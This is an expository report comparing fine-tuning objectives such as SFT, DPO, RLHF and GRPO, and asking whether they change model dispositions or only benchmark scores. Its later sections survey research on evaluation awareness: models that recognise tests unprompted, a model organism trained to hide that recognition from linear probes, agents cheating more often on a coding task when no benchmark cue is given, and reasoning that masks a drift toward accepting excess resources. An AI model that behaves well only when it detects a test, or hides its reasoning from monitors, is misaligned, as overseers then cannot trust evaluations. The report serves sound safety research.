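# Do fine-tuning objectives change a language model's dispositions or only its benchmark scores?

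## How the training objectives work and where they differ

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the network on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The resulting base model continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse harmful requests or keep a consistent manner of speaking. Those habits come from post-training, or fine-tuning, in which developers train the same weights further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and post-training about nine.

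A fine-tuning method's objective is the quantity it raises or lowers. A developer can train a model to imitate good answers, learn from pairs of better and worse ones, earn rewards, copy another model, or compete with an earlier version of itself. The question in this report is whether the choice of objective changes a model's dispositions, meaning its lasting tendencies to flatter, deceive, refuse or keep a steady character, or only its benchmark scores. Three features of an objective matter here: where the training text comes from, whether training makes bad answers less likely, and what keeps the model near its starting point.

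In the formulas below, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer. These probabilities are tiny, so the formulas use natural logarithms. A log-probability of −20 is a probability of about two in a billion.

### Imitation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers token by token:

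$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is larger when the model gives less probability to the tokens of the given answer. It is lowest when the model's distribution over answers matches the distribution in the data. The answers come from people or, increasingly, from a stronger model. SFT is therefore off-policy, meaning that the model learns from text it did not produce. An on-policy method trains the model on answers it has just sampled, so training corrects mistakes the model actually makes.

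The SFT loss has no term that specifically lowers the probability of bad answers. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, showed the effect of this by fine-tuning a small model (OPT-350M) on only the chosen answers from a dataset of human preferences, in which each prompt has a chosen and a rejected answer. The log-probability of the rejected answers rose along with that of the chosen ones, and sometimes exceeded it. The model had learned the general form of a dialogue reply, which good and bad replies largely share.

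The SFT loss also has no term that keeps the model close to where it began. KL-regularised SFT adds one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. *Objective Matters* (Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares six objectives, including this method with a coefficient of 0.001. The paper prints the KL term with a minus sign, which would reward drift, but describes the term as a penalty, so the sign is presumably a mistake. Two of the other objectives, conditional fine-tuning and inoculation prompting,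 keep the SFT loss and change only the prompt.

### Learning from preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) took shape between 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on human comparisons, and 2022, when OpenAI published InstructGPT. The procedure starts from an SFT model. The model produces two answers to each prompt, and people mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. Developers then fit a reward model $r(x, y)$, a network that outputs a single score, so that the scores explain the marks under the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

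$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

An equal score gives even odds, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. In the last step a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), tunes the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

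The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes low-scoring answers less likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the KL penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the output from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops both the reward model and the sampling. Its derivation begins from a known fact about the RLHF objective, namely that its maximum has an exact form:

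$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

The best model multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales so that the total is one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. Solving for the reward, however, gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Let $g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the amount by which the model's log-probability for an answer has risen above the reference model's. Then

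$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

For example, the reference model might give the chosen answer in a pair a log-probability of −22 and the rejected answer −24. After some training, the model gives them −20 and −25. The chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected answer has lost 1, so with a $\beta$ of 0.1, the margin inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The loss is now −log σ(0.3), or about 0.554, down from 0.693 when the margin was zero at the start.

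If both values fall by a further 3, to −23 and −28, the chosen answer has lost 1 relative to the reference and the rejected answer has lost 4. The difference is still 3, so the DPO loss is still 0.554. Yet the model is now about twenty times less likely to give the chosen answer than it was before this drop, and less likely than before training began. The SFT loss on that answer rises from 20 to 23. DPO training can therefore reduce its own loss while making the preferred answer less likely.

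The reference model constrains the model less tightly in DPO than in RLHF. Its two log-probabilities for any given pair are constants, and they only shift the point at which the loss flattens out. The model is restrained because the gradient on a pair fades as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could produce degenerate output.

Values of $\beta$ do not carry over from one recipe to another. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrained Olmo 3 to test methods for detecting training data, used a $\beta$ of 5. On the pair above, that would give a margin of 15 and a loss of almost zero. Such values are probably meant for length-normalised DPO, the variant used in *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which divides each log-probability by the length of the answer. If both answers are 20 tokens long, the margin is then 5 × 3/20, or 0.75.

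Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), the method that Hong and colleagues proposed, puts imitation and contrast into one loss and needs no reference model. Let $P$ be the answer's average probability per token (the exponential of its mean log-probability), and let the odds be $P/(1-P)$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) + \lambda \left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\text{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

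ORPO gives its contrast term a small weight, with $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 in the larger models. In the worked example, again with 20-token answers, the odds ratio barely moves when both answers become less likely, going from 1.45 to 1.42. But the SFT term, averaged per token, rises from 1.00 to 1.15, so ORPO penalizes this change while DPO does not.

Vennemeyer and colleagues write both the DPO and ORPO losses using only the margin $\log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l)$, which leaves out DPO's reference model and ORPO's odds. If their code matches these formulas, their DPO treats a pair that the starting model already ranks correctly as partly learned. This changes the strength of each pair's update but not its direction.

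### Rewards from a checker

For some tasks a program can tell whether an answer is right. Lambert and colleagues gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to training on such tasks: the reward model gives way to a check against a known solution, and only a correct answer earns a reward. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes saves the memory for one set of model weights. The advantage of answer $i$ and the quantity to maximise are

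$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t} \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. The clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio far from one in a single update. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing.

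Ettinger and colleagues loosened the anchor when they trained Olmo 3. They removed the KL term from this recipe because it restricted updates and training stayed stable without it. Clipping still limits each step, but not the total distance travelled. They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation, because this inflates the weight of questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. Some of their rewards are not verifiable. About a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning model are general chat, where another language model, Qwen3 32B, grades the answer between 0 and 1.

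### Copying a teacher, and playing against oneself

In distillation a student model learns from a teacher model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separate three arrangements that often go under the one name. In SFT on teacher text, the student imitates answers that the teacher wrote. In off-policy distillation the text is the same, but the student matches the teacher's full distribution over next tokens. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student sampled. In its common form the objective is

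$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Minimizing the KL divergence from student to teacher tends to make tokens less likely when the student gives them more probability than the teacher does. The penalty in RLHF has the same form, with the starting model as the teacher, so the same term can keep a model close to its starting point or move it toward a different model.

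Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) builds preference pairs without anyone expressing a preference. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from an SFT model and its own SFT dataset. In each round $t$ the current model $\pi_t$ answers the dataset's prompts. The dataset's answer $y$ then serves as the chosen one and the model's answer $y'$ as the rejected one:

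$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

With this loss function, SPIN's formula is DPO's with the previous round's model as the reference, so the reference changes every round. Training stops improving the model once the distribution of its answers matches the dataset's, so SPIN cannot make a model better than the answers it copies.

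The table sets the methods side by side.

| Objective | Source of the training text | Negative signal | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | None | None |
| KL-regularised SFT | People or another model | None | KL penalty to the starting model |
| RLHF | The model itself | Low reward | KL penalty to the SFT model |
| DPO | Fixed pairs, often from other models | Rejected answer | Reference model inside the loss |
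| ORPO | Fixed pairs | Rejected answer, lightly weighted | Imitation of the chosen answer |
| RLVR with GRPO | The model itself | Answers below the group average | KL penalty in the original, dropped in Olmo 3 |
| On-policy distillation | The model itself | Tokens the teacher finds less likely | None to the start; pull toward the teacher |
| SPIN | Dataset (chosen) and previous round's model (rejected) | The model's own earlier answers | Previous round's model |

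### Why RLHF and DPO ought to agree, and why they may not

Rafailov and colleagues proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal model, although the two methods differ in every column of the table. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best model. Every family of such rewards includes one of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO therefore loses nothing by fitting that expression to the comparisons instead of fitting a reward model and then maximising its score.

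If this held in practice, the choice between the two would be a matter of engineering. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every answer have the same dispositions, however they were trained, so any difference in flattery or honesty would have to come from the data or from $\beta$. But the result requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the comparisons cover the answers the model might give, that the network be flexible enough to represent the optimum, and that training reach it. The DPO recipe draws its comparisons from the reference model to help meet the coverage requirement.

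Current recipes break several of these conditions at once. Many of the DPO pairs for Olmo 3 come from two outside models, with Qwen3 32B writing the chosen answer and the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B writing the rejected one. The larger model's answer is always labelled as preferred, without anyone comparing the two. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the reward that best explains such labels is $\log(p_C/p_R)$, where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the chosen and the rejected model give to an answer. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a model proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (p_C/p_R)^{1/\beta}$. Training then favours whatever distinguishes the large model's text from the small one's, including differences unrelated to quality. Chen and colleagues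 derive an update of the same form for SPIN, with the dataset in place of the chosen model and the model from the previous round in place of the rejected one.

Training also stops well short of the optimum. Ettinger and colleagues run DPO for one epoch (a single pass over the data) and tune the dataset size as a setting, because scores peak and then fall as training continues. The theorem applies only at the optimum, and where a model stops before then depends on the path training takes. For example, the SPIN and SFT losses both reach their minimum when the model matches the data, but Chen and colleagues got different results from them. Further epochs of SFT on the same dataset added less than one point to an average of six benchmarks, whereas SPIN, starting from a model already trained on that data, raised the average from 58.14 to 63.16.

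Which answers a method covers in training may matter most for dispositions. In the worked example, the DPO loss set the gap between two answers but did not determine which other answers gained the probability the pair lost. RLHF samples and scores such answers during training, but DPO does not, so under DPO their probabilities depend on how the network generalises.

The theorem does not cover SFT, and the choice between SFT and DPO does matter, at least for capability. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B made their reasoning model worse. When they paired the same kind of answer with a poorer one and trained with DPO, the model improved. Answers that no longer helped as examples to imitate were therefore still useful when contrasted with worse ones, although the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the objective, because the rejected answers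 are additional data.

### Adapters and open pipelines

Many experiments on objectives do not update the whole network. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes each selected weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

The matrix $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank $r$ of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. Vennemeyer and colleagues use that rank for all six objectives, with $\alpha$ at 32. Using the same rank makes the comparison fair, but the low rank also limits the kinds of change any objective can make. The adapter itself therefore helps keep the model near its starting point, and Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that full fine-tuning may behave differently.

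Other evidence comes from models whose developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage of training. Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Lambert and colleagues applied SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then length-normalised DPO, then RLVR on mathematics and precise instruction following. For the DPO preference data, GPT-4o judged a mix of answers from the Tülu 3 SFT model and other models. The 8B model's average over twelve benchmarks rose from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after RLVR, so 4.1 of the 4.5 points gained after SFT came in the DPO stage.

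Olmo 3 is fully open, including its pretraining data, and its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models go through the same training stages in the same order. It has a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Instruct uses about 2.2 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 172,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so Instruct goes through two rounds of SFT. According to Blank and colleagues, the preference pairs consist of 125,000 from the two Qwen models, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged among answers from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 from multi-turn conversations. Another set of models, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

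Anyone can download these checkpoints and give them the same test. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the successive stages for Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and the older OLMo 2, the last at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. Such a test can show at which stage a tendency appears, but not, by itself, whether the objective caused it, because the prompts, the source of the answers and the amount of training change along with the loss. If a trait changes sharply between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3, the contrastive loss and the Qwen answers are equally plausible causes until someone varies one and holds the other fixed.

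## What it means to change a disposition and not just a score

When a model flatters users more on a test than it did at the previous checkpoint, it may have become more inclined to flatter users in general, or it may only answer that test differently. Philosophers have argued since the 1920s about what it takes for an object to have a tendency it is not currently showing. Their difficult cases, which involve wires, packing material and antidotes, have close counterparts in language models.

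### The simple conditional analysis and its counterexamples

Dry salt is soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) states this idea generally as the simple conditional analysis, on which an object is disposed to do $R$ in condition $C$ if and only if it would do $R$ if $C$ held. For sycophancy, $C$ might be the user stating a false belief and $R$ the model endorsing it.

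A language model samples its answers, so "would" has to become a probability, and $C$ covers countless different prompts. A proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes, fits this case better. On their account an object has the disposition if it would do $R$ in a suitable proportion of the possible $C$-cases. For a model with weights $\theta$, that proportion is

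$$D_\theta(R, C) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[P_\theta(R \mid c)\big]$$

or the average probability of $R$ over the prompts $c$ that count as instances of $C$. The standard objection is that nobody has a principled way to weight the cases. It applies here too. A benchmark averages over the prompts its makers wrote, and the prompts of ordinary users could give a different figure.

The philosopher C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample to the simple analysis in 1994. In his example, a dead electrical wire is connected to a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and instantly makes it live. The wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. A reversed version of the device makes a live wire go dead whenever something touches it. Schrenk (2010) concludes in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism* that the conditional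 is neither sufficient nor necessary for the disposition. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if the condition that should reveal it makes it go away.

A mask, by contrast, leaves the object unaltered but blocks the process that leads from the stimulus to the response. Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described cases like that of a fragile glass packed in protective material so that it would not break if struck. Bird's own example, which *Teleological Dispositions* discusses, is a poison whose victim takes the antidote in time. A mimicker produces the response in an object that lacks the disposition. Lewis imagined a man who hates styrofoam and tears up any styrofoam dish he hears being struck.

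Lewis repaired the analysis by adding a causal basis, an intrinsic property $B$ of the object. The object has the disposition if, were $C$ to occur and were the object to keep $B$ for long enough, $C$ and $B$ would together cause $R$. This handles finks, since the finkish wire does not keep $B$, but it does not obviously handle masks, because the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. Sungho Choi instead defends the simple analysis by specifying the condition more precisely. On his view, the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but is not disposed to break when struck. Whether or not this is right as metaphysics, the same precision is useful when testing a model, because calling a model sycophantic means little without specifying the conditions under which it is.

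### Finks and masks in a language model

A language model's weights are the causal basis of its dispositions. Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. Two copies of one checkpoint therefore share their dispositions, even if one runs with a system prompt that forbids flattery. The prompt masks any disposition to flatter but doesn't remove it. Any fine-tuning, however, changes some disposition, because it changes the weights and hence the probability of some answer to some prompt. The claim worth testing is the narrower one that an objective changed a particular tendency under conditions that matter.

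The weights stay fixed while a model answers, so a strict fink must act from outside the model. Suppose a service routes every prompt that looks dangerous to a second, more cautious model. A tester who sends dangerous prompts measures only the second model and doesn't observe the first model's tendencies, which remain unchanged. Lewis remarks that a reverse electro-fink can be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker, and this router is much like one.

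Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that a model's written reasoning can hide a change in its disposition. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions, and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Kaplan then tested the models on other behavior, such as whether they would turn down resources and access beyond what their task needed. With reasoning switched on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers turned them down about as often as the one trained only on correct answers (1.2 percentage points less, within the noise). With reasoning switched off, the same model turned them down 30 points less often.

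In a follow-up that capped the length of the model's reasoning, 256 tokens were enough to hide most of the change, reducing the gap from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also checked whether the model was reasoning its way to a bad conclusion and then covering it up, and found that pattern in under 2% of replies. Reasoning pushes every version of the model toward a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences to show, but that ceiling could not account for 30 points. So the disposition had changed, and the default setting masked it.

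Developers worry most about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. Its weights do not change during the test, so this too is a mask, but one inside the model itself. Choi argues that internal masks are impossible, because an object whose own makeup would always prevent a response is not disposed to give it. Randolph Clarke and others disagree. The dispute mostly doesn't matter for language models, because the mask is not always present. The same weights can be disposed to flatter in ordinary use and not to flatter when the prompt looks like a test, and a benchmark that looks like a test measures only the second disposition.

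### Capabilities, scores, personas and goals

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to bring it out, and a disposition is what it does without such help. A model that knows the capital of Australia but agrees with a user who says it is Sydney has the capability to answer correctly and a disposition to withhold the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to test detection. It classes the ability to tell a test from real use as a capability, and considering the question unprompted and acting on the answer as a propensity. It measures only the capability.

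A score estimates $D_\theta(R, C)$ from one set of prompts, in one format, usually with one judge. Either the score or the disposition can change without the other. Adding or removing a mask changes only the score, while in Kaplan's model only the disposition changes.

A persona is a cluster of dispositions, covering tone, values and self-description, that a model shows together. The nearest philosophical notion is the multi-track disposition, which has many pairs of condition and response. Fragility, for example, includes both shattering when struck and snapping when twisted. A single sycophancy rate can change while the rest of the persona stays the same. Personality questionnaires are an imperfect attempt to measure the whole cluster.

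Goals are harder to establish than any of these. Saying that a model deceives means that it knowingly misleads, which attributes a belief and an aim to it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether such descriptions predict what models do, and found that they work poorly for early language models and well for highly capable ones. This gives some support for speaking of beliefs in current models, but the rate of a single behaviour is not enough to identify a goal, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model might refuse to falsify a log because it is honest or because it expects the grader to check. Either model would pass the same test, but only the honest one would keep refusing when it expected nobody to check.

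### When a model recognises the test

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked which were which. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript receives a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each developer's family the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that the distinction can also be detected in a model's internal activations. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier on those activations, called a linear probe, separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

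A model's unprompted comments about being tested are a poor guide to whether it has recognised a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

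Donnelly and colleagues built a model to study cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so in its reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that print a section sign (§) whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then used SFT and DPO to stop the model from discussing tests in its reasoning while keeping the sign in its answers. The sign served as a label for whether the model recognized each prompt as a test. The team tried ten linear probes and two newer methods of reading activations, all built on the original model, and none recovered the label reliably. For now, developers have no dependable way to tell whether a model had silently recognized a test when it gave a particular answer.

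Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and here the findings conflict. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. As peralice stresses, these results come from one environment and a few days' work, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is too large to ignore.

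OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models reacted to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, in evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation raised performance substantially, and telling it an incorrect purpose lowered performance. A model's guess about what the test rewards therefore seems to matter more than knowing that it is being tested, and a wrong guess can make a model look worse than it is. The two findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added both announced a benchmark and named agent behaviour as its subject.

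Anthropic has begun to look directly for the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge with access to internal readings scored audit transcripts. The judge found that in 43% of them, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that this figure doesn't show the direction or size of the change in behaviour, and proposes aiming for evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

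Training stages with different objectives change how often tests are mentioned in a model's output. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked o3 through reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of reasoning that mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) ran 444 harmful or adversarial prompts through successive checkpoints of the 32B Think model. Mentions of being tested were common after SFT, dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RLVR.

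A DPO checkpoint and an RLVR checkpoint could therefore get different safety scores because they change their behavior by different amounts when they recognize a test. The earlier study, whose prompts and judge Bharadwaj and Kirk reused, found that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 points more often when their answers mentioned a test. Part of that gap arises because the prompts that most resemble tests are also the ones models refuse anyway. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared answers to the same prompt, the gap varied a good deal between checkpoints, with a noisy upward trend during RLVR.

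### Whether a test measures what it names

Even a model that never notices it is being tested can get a misleading score, because the test may not measure what its title says. Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to, for things such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to benchmarks. A test has face validity if it looks like a reasonable measure and content validity if its items cover the important parts of the phenomenon. It has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity if they don't correlate with results from tests of different things. It has criterion validity if its results correlate with an outcome outside the test, such as user complaints about flattery.

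The simplest mathematical version is the latent factor model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses for capabilities. Its usual form is

$$s_{ij} = \mu_j + \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of model $i$ on test $j$, $\mu_j$ is the test's average, $f_i$ is the model's level of the unobserved trait, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test responds to that trait, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else. If several sycophancy tests share one factor, their scores should rise and fall together across models. If they do not, then "DPO raises sycophancy" may be true of one test and false of the next without any contradiction.

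Researchers can easily overlook discriminant validity, which requires that a test of one trait not measure a different one. For example, if a test of flattery counts how often a model agrees with users' false statements, a model that knows less will agree more because it misses more of the errors. An objective that damages knowledge will then look like one that teaches flattery. To separate the two, researchers can ask the same questions with and without the user's opinion and measure the difference in the model's answers.

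Internal measurements have the same weakness. Kaplan measured activations along a direction that published code associates with power-seeking, and the reading changed steadily with the share of harmful answers in the training data. But training only on correct medical advice also shifted the reading, without making behaviour worse, and that shift was about twice as large as the further shift from adding harmful content. The reading was therefore sensitive to fine-tuning itself, and isolating the effect of the harmful content required a comparison with a harmless fine-tune of the same size.

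### The argument that an objective changed a disposition

With these distinctions in place, the case for an effect of the objective can be set out in steps:

1. Models trained with different objectives, on the same data and for the same amount of training, behave differently.
2. The difference also appears on tasks and in formats that the training did not contain.
3. The difference survives rephrased prompts, pressure from the user and further training.
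4. So the objective changed a disposition.

The premises support the conclusion by ruling out other explanations, but they do not entail it. The argument is only as strong as its weakest case against any of those explanations.

The obvious difficulty with premise 1 is matching the data, and Bharadwaj and Kirk show how much this can matter. They looked at 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data for Olmo 3. The SFT answers, written by DeepSeek-R1, mentioned being tested 21% of the time, compared with 8% for the chosen DPO answers and 1.6% for the rejected ones. They suggest that DPO lowered the model's rate because the chosen answers mention tests less often than the SFT answers. That would be a natural explanation if DPO simply imitated the chosen answers. But DPO trains the model to favor the chosen answers over the rejected ones, which should have pushed the rate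 up, since the chosen answers mention tests more often. Running SFT on the chosen answers alone would help to test the explanation.

The amount of training, rather than the objective, could also explain a change in disposition. Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR than Olmo 3, with the same data and objective, and its outputs mention being tested roughly twice as often. It is also unclear what "the same amount" of training means across objectives, because researchers can match examples, tokens, update steps or distance from the starting model, and each choice can favour a different method.

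Public checkpoints alone cannot settle this. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how often OLMo 2 7B failed to recall information from its prompt. Failures per 400 trials fell from 194 in the base model to 58 after SFT, then to 49 after DPO and 48 after RLVR. SFT came first and had the most failures to fix, so its larger effect may not be due to imitation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a better design. It trains models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, and SFT followed by both DPO and GRPO in either order. Every stage before the last usually receives data balanced between two groups' preferences, so most models enter the final stage with no strong leaning. Differences that appear in that stage therefore depend less on earlier training.

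### Runs and prompts

Chance is another threat to premise 1, and researchers often underestimate it. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce different models. For example, a researcher might train three models with SFT and three with DPO on the same data, then give each model 1,000 prompts from a sycophancy test. The SFT models might score 12, 14 and 19%, an average of 15%, and the DPO models 17, 22 and 24%, an average of 21%.

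One way to analyse this is to pool the prompts, so that 450 sycophantic answers out of 3,000 face 630 out of 3,000. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{3000} + \frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{3000}} \approx 0.0099$$

and the difference of 0.06 is about 6.1 standard errors. A result that extreme would almost never arise by chance if all 6,000 answers were independent. They are not, because answers from one model share that model's training run.

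If the claim is about the objectives, the run is the unit, and there are six of them. The variance among the three scores is 13 in each group (in squared percentage points), so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{13/3 + 13/3} \approx 2.94$ points. That gives

$$t = \frac{21 - 15}{2.94} \approx 2.0$$

with 4 degrees of freedom and a two-sided p-value of about 0.11. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +14 points. The same data that seemed overwhelming are compatible with no effect of the objective at all, and also with a large one.

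More prompts would barely help, because with 1,000 prompts, sampling error accounts for only about 1.5 of the variance of 13, and the rest is real variation between runs. Five runs of each kind with the same averages and spread would bring the p-value down to about 0.03. The experiment would need about seven runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points at the usual 5% threshold. The pooled analysis does establish that these three DPO models, on average, flatter more on this kind of prompt than these three SFT models, which might be all a developer choosing among the six needs to know.

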